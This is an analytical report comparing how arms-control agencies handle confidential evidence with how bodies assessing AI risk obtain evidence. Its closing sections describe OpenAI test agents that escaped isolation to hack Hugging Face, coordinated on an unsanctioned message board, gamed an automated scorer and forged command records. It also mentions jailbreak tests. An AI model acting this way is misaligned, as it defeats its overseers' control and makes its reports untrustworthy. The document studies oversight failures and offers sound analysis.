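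Syria may now be unable to make a complete declaration, even with a cooperative government. It has submitted about 100,000 documents on the old programme (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*). But 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after Syria had reported them, and the army opened an investigation. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Arms Control Today (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*) that he did not expect the declaration ever to be fully accurate, which he blamed partly on Israeli airstrikes and the conflict in the region.

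### What "all declared stockpiles" means

In July 2023, the OPCW announced that its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, after the United States destroyed its last chemical munition in Kentucky on 7 July. The announcement was true and important, but Syria almost certainly still had the undeclared bombs that inspectors found three years later.

The announcement also did not cover all known chemical weapons. The OPCW counts stockpiles separately from weapons made before 1946 and weapons that one country abandoned in another. At the end of 2023, 27,586 of the items that China had declared as abandoned by Japan had still not been destroyed, nor had about 34,000 old munitions in other countries. Many of these had been buried for decades, and they pose a different problem from a modern military stockpile.

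A simple example shows why the percentage of declared weapons destroyed can mislead:

| | Weapons it has | Weapons it declares | Weapons destroyed | Share of declared weapons destroyed | Weapons left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 100 | 60 | 60 | 100% | 40 |
| Country B | 100 | 100 | 90 | 90% | 10 |

Country A has the better percentage because it lied. Similarly, when Syria declared the 42 bombs in 2026, the share of declared weapons destroyed worldwide briefly fell below 100%, even though Syria had become more honest. The OPCW's yearly reports include both the percentage and its doubts about whether declarations are complete, but news reports and politicians' speeches often omit the doubts.

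### Would more publication have caught the errors earlier?

Publication can expose a violation only if the agency already has information that points to it and outsiders can notice something the agency missed or was unwilling to pursue. The table shows whether each case of hidden material or weapons met these two conditions.

| Case | How it came to light | Would publishing the agency's data have helped? |
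|---|---|---|
| Iraq's nuclear programme | Defeat in war, followed by inspections anywhere | Probably not, because the data came from other buildings |
| Iran's nuclear programme | An exile group's announcement | Probably not, although China's export records would have revealed the uranium |
| Libya's nuclear programme | Libya's admission, after the seizure of a ship | Probably not, because the agency did not know about the equipment |
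| South Korea's experiments | South Korea's report under its new protocol | Probably not, because the quantities were tiny |
| Libya's chemical weapons | A new government's declaration | Probably not, because other governments could already see the declaration |
| Syria's chemical weapons | The secretariat's questions, then access under a new government | Perhaps, if details of the gaps had led witnesses to come forward |

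These answers are judgements about what might have happened, and the agencies' files could change some of them. But on the public evidence, better access would have helped more than publishing more of the data the agencies already had. In the clearest example, a new duty to report research led South Korea to disclose experiments that years of ordinary inspections had missed.

Publicity from outside the agency did help in Iran. The exile group named places that the IAEA could then ask to visit, and private analysts published satellite images of Natanz. An agency could benefit from such disclosures even if it kept all its own data secret.

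A stronger argument for publication is that it would show readers how much a conclusion covers. If the IAEA had said each year in the 1980s that its inspectors saw only a few buildings at Tuwaitha and did not look for secret plants elsewhere, that statement would not have exposed the calutrons. But it would have given governments and the public less reason to feel reassured, and they might have pressed for stronger inspections before the Gulf War. The IAEA could have published this without revealing any of Iraq's industrial secrets.

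The same applies to Libya in 2019. If the footnote had been published, readers would have known that the agency was unable to check the material, though the material would still not have been found.

### Why nobody can calculate an error rate

These cases are too few to calculate how often the agencies are wrong. Five involve undeclared nuclear work, in Iraq, Iran, Libya, South Korea and Syria. Five known cases would suggest about six in total if 80% of such violations eventually become public, but 25 if only 20% do. We can't tell from the known cases which percentage is closer to the truth, because they include only violations that became public.

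The known cases may also differ from those still hidden. Many came out because of a war, a change of government or an organised opposition in exile. A stable government with loyal officials could keep a secret for longer, so the known cases may be better evidence of which governments lose control of their secrets than of which ones cheat.

Dividing the known errors by the number of published conclusions would not show how reliable the conclusions are. The IAEA applied safeguards in 183 states in 2019 alone, but many of them had little or no nuclear material, so conclusions about them are easy to get right. One hidden programme can also make many years of conclusions misleading, as Iran's did.

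No broader conclusion is publicly known to have been false. Iraq, Iran, Libya, South Korea and Syria had not received one when their hidden work came to light. This record fits the view that additional protocols make violations easier to find. But a government with something to hide has a reason to avoid an additional protocol, so the states that qualify for the broader conclusion may be those least likely to cheat.

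## Does confidentiality win cooperation, and what do leaks do to it?

In most known cases of hidden weapons work, better access would have helped the agencies more than publishing the data they already had. The main argument for confidentiality is that it improves access, because governments are more willing to admit inspectors and share secret information if the agency can protect it. If so, leaks should make governments less cooperative. There is fairly good evidence that confidentiality improves access, but much less that the most common kind of leak has reduced cooperation.

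### Why governments keep evidence to themselves

*Secrets in Global Governance*, a 2020 book by the political scientists Carnegie and Carson, describes a "disclosure dilemma" that a government can face when it has evidence that another is breaking a treaty. Publishing the evidence could help to punish the violator, which they call an incrimination benefit. But it could also reveal how the government obtained the evidence, so that the violator and others learn to hide better, which they call an adaptation cost. There is a dilemma only if both are present. A government has little reason to share evidence that incriminates an ally, and it can simply publish evidence that reveals nothing sensitive.

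During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, for example, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves. Serb forces then returned to the graves, removed the remains and scattered them.

Carnegie and Carson's draft of *Secrets in Global Governance* explains why publishing a conclusion without the sensitive details often fails. Investigators cannot check a bare accusation or follow it up, and other governments may suspect manipulation because the accuser usually has an interest in the result. Sharing the details only with close allies is not enough either. The United States might trust the United Kingdom and Australia with raw intelligence about a nuclear programme, but also need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's Board.

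If an agency can keep secrets, a government can show its intelligence to a few officials there without making it public. The officials compare it with other sources and, if they have the power, send inspectors. The agency then publishes its conclusion. It can cite the inspectors' own samples and photographs instead of the original intelligence, so nobody has to reveal the source.

It also makes sense for national intelligence agencies and international inspectors to divide the work. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) argues that the agencies are better at finding the first signs of secret work, while the inspectors have the legitimacy to visit a site and confirm or disprove an allegation.

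Companies face a similar dilemma with commercial secrets. In a trade dispute with the European Union over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to give details of its companies' costs, saying competitors could use them. Other governments could not tell whether South Korea was protecting its companies or hiding a violation.

### The evidence from the IAEA

Until the early 1990s, the IAEA mostly checked what states reported about themselves. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme, the agency began to accept intelligence from its members about other members, and it improved how it protected that intelligence.

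Carnegie and Carson (2020) used this change to test their theory in the book chapter *Nuclear Proliferation*. They collected new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and analysed every case of nuclear proliferation they could identify. They found that stronger protection led governments to share more intelligence, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. Their documents came from the IAEA, the CIA's online reading room and several historical archives, according to their earlier article on the same research, *Replication Data for*.

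The first result is easier to believe than the second. Governments have reason to share more with an agency that protects their sources, and the United States gave the IAEA intelligence that helped it insist on visiting more sites in Iran. But the IAEA also gained other tools in the 1990s, such as environmental sampling and the additional protocol. The Cold War had just ended too, and Carnegie and Carson say this made the reforms possible. Any of these changes could have made governments more willing to share intelligence, or less willing to build secret plants.

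A fall in the number of suspected facilities is also ambiguous, because governments could have feared detection and built fewer, or hidden them better.

Secret disclosures are also hard to count. Historical archives contain only what someone has released, so the intelligence that the IAEA protected best may be missing. This could bias the results in either direction, because the number of known disclosures falls when the agency is more careful and rises when the press takes more interest in its work.

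Carnegie and Carson also interviewed people who worked with confidential information, and reported in the draft that sensitive information rarely leaked from the organisations they studied. One interviewee admitted that member states expected a few countries known for cyber espionage to get into some of the organisation's systems, but used the systems anyway because they still kept the information from almost everyone else. Imperfect confidentiality can therefore still be useful. However, officials have a reason to vouch for their own organisation, and may not know about every theft.

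### When inspections reveal too much

The disclosure dilemma is mainly about governments that have evidence against others. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) instead considers the inspected state. An inspection that shows whether a military base contains banned weapons may also show how to attack it, which Coe and Vaynman call the trade-off between transparency and security.

Their mathematical model has two states, one that might arm in secret and one that monitors it. In each period, a secret attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the monitor detects it with probability τ. The first state will keep to an agreement only if it expects to lose at least as much by cheating as it would gain:

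δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is the largest reward the monitor can offer for compliance, which the cheat loses when caught. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapon than under punishment, k is the cost of trying to build it, and δ is a number slightly below 1 that gives future gains less weight than present ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.2, S is 10, k is 1 and δ is 0.99. If the weapon is worth 30 to the state (G = 30), the monitor needs at least a 37% chance of detecting an attempt in each period. If it is worth 50, the monitor needs at least an 87% chance.

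The inspected state also needs protection, because more openness gives the monitor more military information. At some point, the monitor would gain more by using that information in an attack than by keeping the agreement. This limits how open the inspected state can safely be. If the monitor would have a 60% chance of detecting an attempt at that limit, an agreement is possible in the first example, where 37% is enough, but not in the second, which needs more than 60%.

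A trusted agency could raise the limit. If its inspectors saw everything but told the rival government only whether the inspected state was complying, that state could be more open without helping its rival. Coe and Vaynman think this would in principle avoid the trade-off altogether. In practice, the inspected state has to believe that its rival will not infiltrate the agency, and the rival has to believe that the agency will report any cheating it finds.

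Iraq in the 1990s had good reason to doubt the inspectors' discretion. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The office responsible for hiding Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning about his security. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discussed whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it still had banned weapons, although it had suspended its programmes by 1996.

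A technical solution can sometimes reduce the need for trust. When the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, American officials first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories. The two sides agreed on narrower inspections. At one production site, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

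Coe and Vaynman make a good case that fear of exposure limited inspections in Iraq. Their further claim that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off is doubtful. By March 2003 IAEA inspectors could visit any site and had found no revived nuclear programme, yet Cheney dismissed their findings.

### What secrecy does not justify

An agency that relies on governments for intelligence also gives them influence over whom it investigates. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge this in their book, where they compare the flow of sensitive information to a tap that governments can turn on and off. According to *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of the book in *Ethics & International Affairs*, the United States shares more intelligence with the IAEA than any other country, so the agency has scrutinized Iran more than Pakistan, an American ally.

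Iran and Pakistan are an imperfect comparison. Iran has to place all its nuclear material under safeguards and Pakistan does not, so the agency would have paid more attention to Iran even without American intelligence. A better test would compare two treaty members with similar nuclear programmes, one friendly to the United States and one not.

Governments that might be accused have long objected to the IAEA's use of intelligence. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs 2012) reports that Russian diplomats changed the agency's phrase "information-driven safeguards" to "intelligence-driven". Iran's ambassador said that Western countries wanted to enter the "national security domain" of developing countries. Hibbs also wrote that a government may reduce the quality of a photograph before giving it to the IAEA, to hide what its cameras can do, which makes it harder to tell whether the photograph is authentic.

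Careful checking reduces the danger of false evidence, as it did with the Niger documents in 2003, but it cannot correct for evidence that a government never shares. An agency that can reject a forged document about Iran still can't ask for a genuine one about a country friendly to that government if it doesn't know the document exists.

The agencies also keep more secret than the case for secrecy justifies. That case supports protecting an informant, a satellite's capabilities or a company's production process, but it gives little reason to leave the missed check in Sevastopol out of the public version of the report for 2019, since this omission protected no intelligence source or trade secret. Carnegie and Carson's solution even depends on the agency telling everyone, at the last stage, what it concluded.

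### Restricted reports in the press

The IAEA's reports on Iran are restricted when the secretariat sends them to member states, but their contents usually appear in the news soon afterwards. The IAEA circulated one such report on 13 November 2026. The Associated Press saw it the same day, according to its article *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), and Reuters quoted from it that day in an article about the uninspected enrichment plant. Neither news agency named its source.

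Leaks like this look more like early publication than the loss of a secret. The secretariat writes these reports for many governments, some of them hostile to each other, so it already has to leave out anything it cannot trust them all with. The Board also often publishes the reports. For example, the IAEA report of 12 November 2025 became public on 20 November, so a leak on the first day would have revealed its contents about a week early.

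The leaks still have drawbacks. The public first sees only the passages that a journalist selected, and readers cannot check them against the full report until the Board releases it. In its November 2026 article, the Associated Press added that the Bushehr power plant was the only facility the IAEA had inspected in Iran since June 2025. Readers could find this mistake because the agency's report of a year earlier, by then officially published, also records inspections at four facilities in Tehran.

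Leaks may also lead the secretariat to write less, because it expects the press to read every report. This might help explain the vagueness about Iran's uranium that the Institute for Science and International Security criticised in June 2026, but there is no direct evidence that it does.

The Board could avoid some of these problems by agreeing in advance to release country reports on the day the secretariat circulates them. Governments would lose the few days they now have to study a report before the public can read it, but in Iran's case they have already largely lost that time.

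A leak of raw evidence is more serious. In November 2012 the Associated Press published an Iranian document with calculations of the power of a nuclear explosion. The AP said officials of a country critical of Iran's nuclear programme had provided the document to strengthen the case for stopping the programme. Hibbs thought the IAEA had probably already seen the document and had discussed internally whether it was genuine. Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's Director General, would neither confirm nor deny that the agency knew of it.

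The public learned little from the 2012 leak, because outsiders did not know enough about the document to judge it. The leak also gave Iran and Russia an example of what they feared, a government using the press to promote an accusation that the IAEA had not made. The agency could not correct the record without discussing intelligence it had promised to protect. The Douma leaks differed because the documents came from inside the OPCW and contained an objection that the organisation had not answered in public.

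### Break-ins

Hackers have also targeted both agencies. In April 2018 Dutch intelligence officers caught four Russian military intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, with a car full of equipment for breaking into wireless networks. The Netherlands expelled them and announced the case that October. Russia denied the accusation. The OPCW was dealing with the Salisbury poisoning and the Douma attack at the time, so a successful break-in could have exposed evidence or the identities of witnesses.

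The IAEA's best-known case was less serious. In November 2012 hackers posted the contact details of experts who had worked with the agency and demanded that the experts call for an investigation of Israel's nuclear activities. The IAEA said the details came from an old server it had already shut down.

These hackers wanted publicity, but a foreign intelligence service would normally keep quiet about what it had stolen, so the inspected state might never learn that its enemy had the information. Such a theft could do much more damage than a newspaper article, and no count of known leaks would include it.

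### Iran's accusations in 2025

In the spring of 2025, Iran and the IAEA accused each other of misusing confidential information. In its report of 31 May, the IAEA said that Iran had been collecting and analysing highly confidential agency documents, and that this raised serious concerns about Iran's willingness to cooperate. Iran rejected the accusation as defamatory in a 19-page analysis dated 3 June.

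A few days later, Iranian officials announced that Iran's intelligence services had taken thousands of documents out of Israel, including some about nuclear sites. Iran's intelligence ministry also accused the IAEA of giving Israeli officials information that led to the assassination of Iranian nuclear scientists. Grossi responded to the announcement on 9 June, saying the documents seemed to concern Soreq, an Israeli nuclear research centre. He also repeated the agency's own complaint and called Iran's possession of IAEA documents "bad".

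| Claim | Public evidence | How far it is established |
|---|---|---|
| Iran obtained confidential IAEA documents | The IAEA's statement in its report, which Grossi repeated in public | The agency states it as a fact, and Iran disputes it |
| Iran took nuclear documents from Israel | Iran's announcement, which came without proof, and Grossi's remark about Soreq | Grossi's remark suggests that Iran had some real material, but does not confirm how much or how Iran got it |
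| The IAEA gave Israel information that led to the killing of scientists | Iran's account of documents it says it took from Israel | Unproven |
| Confidential IAEA reports on Iran reach the press | Articles that quote them on the day of circulation | Documented |

Proving the third claim would require showing that particular information went from the IAEA to Israel and that Israel did not already have it. Finding a scientist's name in both countries' files would not be enough, because the UN Security Council had publicly named two of the scientists on Iran's list, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and Fereydoon Abbasi, when it sanctioned them in 2007.

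The United States reportedly misused inspections in Iraq, so the accusation is not absurd. But that precedent is evidence only that a government can misuse an inspection agency, not that the IAEA helped to kill anyone in Iran.

### Did leaks cost the IAEA its access to Iran?

Iran was already limiting inspections before these accusations. In February 2021 it stopped applying its additional protocol, along with its other commitments under the 2015 nuclear agreement. In its May 2025 report, the IAEA also complained that Iran had cleaned up sites that inspectors wanted to examine and had rejected some experienced inspectors.

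Cooperation broke down completely with the war in June 2025, when the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. Iran's president signed the law suspending cooperation on 2 July. In a letter that November, Iran told the agency that any cooperation depended on a decision by Iran's Supreme National Security Council.

Events since then suggest that the attacks mattered more than leaks. Between late August and early November 2025, during a pause in the fighting, Iran allowed 11 inspections by its own count. They covered the Bushehr plant and the four facilities in Tehran, none of which the attacks had damaged. The accusations about confidential information were still unresolved, although the unpublished Cairo arrangement may have dealt with Iran's concerns about it. New attacks in February 2026 interrupted the inspections again, but inspectors were back at Bushehr by September.

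Earlier leaks were not enough to make Iran refuse access either. Three years after the Associated Press published the document on nuclear explosions, Iran agreed to more intrusive inspections, and in January 2016 it began to apply its additional protocol provisionally.

Iran put the military threat first when it explained its position to the IAEA in November 2026, saying that talks on resuming inspections could not go ahead while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites. It also complained that the United States had offered up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to make sure that nobody "disclosed, misused or exploited" such information. The public learned of this request because someone leaked the confidential report that described it.

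The demand for confidentiality may be partly a pretext. A government that wanted to hide enriched uranium would make the same complaint as one that feared another attack, and the IAEA cannot tell the two apart without access. But the fear of attack is reasonable, as the enrichment plant at Isfahan shows. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is. Diplomats told Reuters they believed it was inside the tunnels at Isfahan. An inspection would establish its location, which could help Israel or the United States choose a target if the information reached them.

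A leak of the uranium's location is far more dangerous to Iran when another country is threatening to bomb the site. The IAEA could offer to verify the uranium and tell the Board how much there was without saying where, since its agreement with Iran limits what it may pass on even to the Board. Iran would still have to trust the agency to keep the location secret, and the United States and Israel would have to accept a figure they could not check themselves.

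## What confidential evidence do international AI assessments use now?

International assessments of AI rely mainly on published research, because no treaty gives an international body the right to inspect an AI company. Companies share much of the most relevant evidence, such as tests of unreleased models and records of what those models have done, with only a few outsiders. The IAEA, by contrast, can report publicly that Iran has kept its inspectors out, because a treaty gives them a right to be there.

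### The international bodies

Three international bodies now assess AI risks. The table shows what each can obtain and what happens to it.

| Body | What it may demand from developers | What it works from | What it publishes | Who sees the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Nothing | Published research, and comments from companies on drafts | A full report about once a year, with shorter updates | It has no restricted edition |
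| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Nothing | Existing research and informal talks with outside experts | A yearly report, and briefs on particular subjects | Its rules provide for no restricted edition |
| International network of government AI institutes | Nothing, as a network | Tests that the institutes run together | Methods and results of the joint tests | Each institute keeps what it learns under its own agreements with companies |

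The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. More than 100 experts contribute to it under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and about 30 governments nominate advisers. The second edition came out in February 2026. Companies can comment on drafts but do not have to give the writers access to their internal files.

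The UN Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created it, the Panel writes assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research". The resolution gives the Panel no power to demand documents, contains no rules for handling secrets, and excludes military AI from the Panel's scope. The Panel will not set rules or enforce standards, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*.

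In its first report, published in July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that, despite some legal duties of disclosure, "government experts primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". Companies also design most of the safety tests they have to pass. The Panel concluded that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, because AI has no equivalent of the independent testing of medicines and aircraft.

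The Panel's source for this passage was the International AI Safety Report. Bengio chairs that report and is one of the Panel's two co-chairs. The passage is probably right, but agreement between the two bodies is not independent confirmation.

The network of government institutes dates from November 2024, and its members renamed it in December 2025 to emphasise measurement and evaluation. Its joint tests mainly check whether institutes in different countries get the same results from the same test. The first two used models that anyone could download, including Meta's Llama 3.1, so the institutes needed no confidential information from the developers. Some institutes also test unreleased models, but under separate agreements with companies.

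### Freedom to publish

No government or UN official has to approve the UN Panel's findings. This is a clear advantage over the IAEA's secretariat, which needs the Board's permission to release even its yearly Statement. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments wanted to limit the UN's role to administrative and logistical support, partly because UN bodies compete for mandates and money.

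Governments risk little by allowing this freedom, because the Panel holds no confidential declarations it could reveal. If a panel had access to companies' test results, the companies, and perhaps governments, would probably demand a right of review.

Readers who cannot check the evidence also need to know who is assessing it. Panel members must disclose conflicts of interest, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. It does require donations to be public, and the Panel's July report lists Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as donors. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Such ties do not show that a finding is wrong, but they are a good reason to publish the members' disclosures, which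 would reveal no company's secrets.

### The Panel's first brief

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, were supposed to be working in isolation on a test of hacking skills. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made the incident the subject of its first brief, which it announced on 21 September in the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

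The Panel found that three conditions for losing control of AI were all present in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. It thought the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control.

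In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected that the Panel treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical problem with the model. They also criticised the Panel's "structural opacity".

Settling that dispute would require evidence about how OpenAI trained the agents and why its safeguards failed. The Panel could not order OpenAI to provide this evidence, so it had to rely on published accounts and what people chose to tell it.

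### Pooled results in the United Kingdom

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has seen much more confidential evidence than the UN Panel. It tests leading models from several companies, sometimes before release. The companies cooperate voluntarily and could stop if they thought the institute had treated them unfairly.

The institute's Frontier AI Trends Report, first published in December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 models since November 2023. It mostly reports trends across models without naming them. For example, models' success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks rose from about 10% in early 2024 to about 50% in 2025. The institute's experts also looked for "universal jailbreaks", methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. They needed ten minutes to find one for one model and more than seven hours for another model released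 six months later.

The second result shows that safeguards can improve quickly, but readers cannot tell which company improved them. Pooling results makes it easier for companies to cooperate, but it also hides which company has the weakest safeguards. The institute does sometimes name models, as in 2024, when it and its American counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

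### Filed reports in the European Union

Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice sets out the details. Companies that sign it promise to send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model the rules cover, and to meet deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Companies that do not sign have to show in some other way that they comply with the law.

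The code requires companies to publish much less. A company must publish summaries of its framework and model reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. The full reports go to the AI Office, whose staff have a legal duty to protect trade secrets.

The Commission can also demand documents. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the law gives the UN Panel and governments outside the EU no right to see what the Commission obtains.

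### Anonymous incidents in California

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

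From January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

Anonymity may not do much to hide a company's identity, because only a few companies build such models. If the first report mentioned a group of agents that attacked another company in July 2026, readers would know whose they were. The OPCW has the same problem with its small number of Schedule 1 facilities. The office could avoid this by describing incidents very vaguely, but then the public would learn little from the report.

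The definition of a critical incident is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception counts if the model uses it to evade its developer's controls or monitoring, does so outside a test designed to provoke it, and thereby shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could disagree about whether the attack on Hugging Face qualifies.

A developer also cannot report what it has not noticed. OpenAI did not know that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

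### METR's investigation at OpenAI

After the attack, OpenAI let three outsiders study its records. Two worked for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. OpenAI (2026) announced the assessment on 29 July and said that METR and Redwood Research would publish its terms.

The results appeared on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

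The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice when they found gaps in the data. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of access to its models for the analysis. The table lists the main evidence.

| Evidence | What OpenAI provided | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Message board | About 1.2 million entries, many of them fragments of files | Agents also communicated elsewhere |
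| Agents' transcripts | About 1,300, including the agents' written reasoning | Most were missing small parts |
| Staff | Conversations with nine researchers | The investigators relied on staff to explain how OpenAI had assembled the data |
| The main model | No access | The investigators could not test how it would behave in other situations |
| OpenAI's computer systems | No direct access | The investigators had to ask for each set of data |

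The main model, a research prototype, accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

### What the investigators could not ask

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed. Several other subjects were out of scope:

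- whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern;
- how it had arisen in training;
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked;
- how far the agents had compromised computer systems;
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were adequate.

OpenAI also set the period, which officially ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July.

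These limits excluded much of what the UN Panel and its critics later disagreed about. The Panel was most worried about training, while Tucker and colleagues were most worried about corporate oversight. On both subjects, the public depends heavily on OpenAI's account. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that it had investigated why its safeguards failed, and that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, had validated key findings. But OpenAI chose and engaged these advisers, and METR and Redwood did not see the technical report before it was published.

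### Who controlled the text

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except for a general description of the scope and terms of their work. It also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

In return, the investigators could tell readers whether any important redaction had gone unmentioned. They state at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. One redaction they noted concerns how the company trained and used the main model.

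In this respect the report is better than the IAEA's published account of 2019, which did not indicate that inspectors had missed a check in Ukraine. An agency could do the same without revealing secrets if someone who had read the restricted version stated whether the public version omits anything that would change a reader's view.

On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on a copy of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* argued that nobody should call it independent, because OpenAI could redact the text and could refuse to invite the investigators next time. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the team return for more data.

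The objection about future access is serious, because an evaluator who depends on invitations has a reason to be polite even if nobody makes a threat. But the published findings embarrassed OpenAI, and the investigators described the restrictions in detail, so treating the report as the company's own goes too far. The report is good evidence on the questions that OpenAI let the investigators ask.

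### Were the records complete?

The investigators could study the transcripts they had, but like a nuclear inspector with a state's declaration, they also needed to know whether any were missing. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later supplied 1,196, some of which were also in the first set, found by searching for agents that had used the message board.

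To test whether this was enough, the investigators chose 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the transcript behind each. They concluded that agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, the data contained a bit over 90% of that activity.

This was a sensible check, but a sample of 100 can miss small gaps. If a share *m* of the messages came from agents whose transcripts were missing, the chance that a random sample of 100 would include none of those messages is:

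P(none) = (1 − m)¹⁰⁰

If *m* were 5%, the sample would have only a 0.6% chance of missing the gap. If *m* were 1%, that chance would be 37%. The method is therefore good at showing that most of the evidence is there, but much less able to show that nobody has withheld a few important transcripts.

The sample also came from OpenAI's copy of the message board, so the investigators were comparing one set of the company's records with another, whereas an IAEA inspector can compare a plant's books with a measurement of the nuclear material. The investigators looked for signs of redaction and found none, and they had no particular reason to suspect OpenAI of hiding anything.

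The agents had also tampered with the evidence. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The examples the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out more careful forgeries.

The three investigators also could not read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of words or word fragments. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that made up about 5% of the agents in the incident. It often accepted the agents' view of their behaviour too readily, and it made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. A different developer's model would have reduced this problem, though the company might have been reluctant to show its records to a competitor's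 system.

### The gap between invitations and inspections

The table compares METR's investigation and the EU's law with a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

| | METR at OpenAI | EU law | IAEA comprehensive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to declare | None | Developers document the most capable models and report serious incidents | The state declares all its nuclear material |
| Who decides what outsiders examine | The company and the evaluator, by agreement | The Commission, within the law | The IAEA, within the agreement |
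| Routine inspections on site | No | No, although the Commission can evaluate a model | Yes |
| Who can keep findings from the public | The company | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets | The Board and the inspected state |
| What can follow a refusal | No investigation | A fine | A finding of non-compliance, and referral to the Security Council |

The EU comes closest to the nuclear arrangement, since it can demand information from developers and punish those that refuse. But it relies mostly on developers' own documents and makes no regular visits to look for models or incidents they left out. California's SB 53 also requires reports but creates no inspection programme to check them.

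No international body receives a list of the most capable AI models that companies have built, including those they use only internally, or of the serious incidents those models have caused. The IAEA has a list of Iran's declared facilities, so it can report how many its inspectors have not reached. Without such a list for AI, the UN Panel cannot report what share of the relevant models or incidents outsiders have examined.

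METR has made a proposal that would fill part of this gap. Its Frontier Risk Report documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work. A complete log would resemble a state's declaration, but keeping one would be voluntary, and an outsider would still need a right to search for incidents the company had failed to record.

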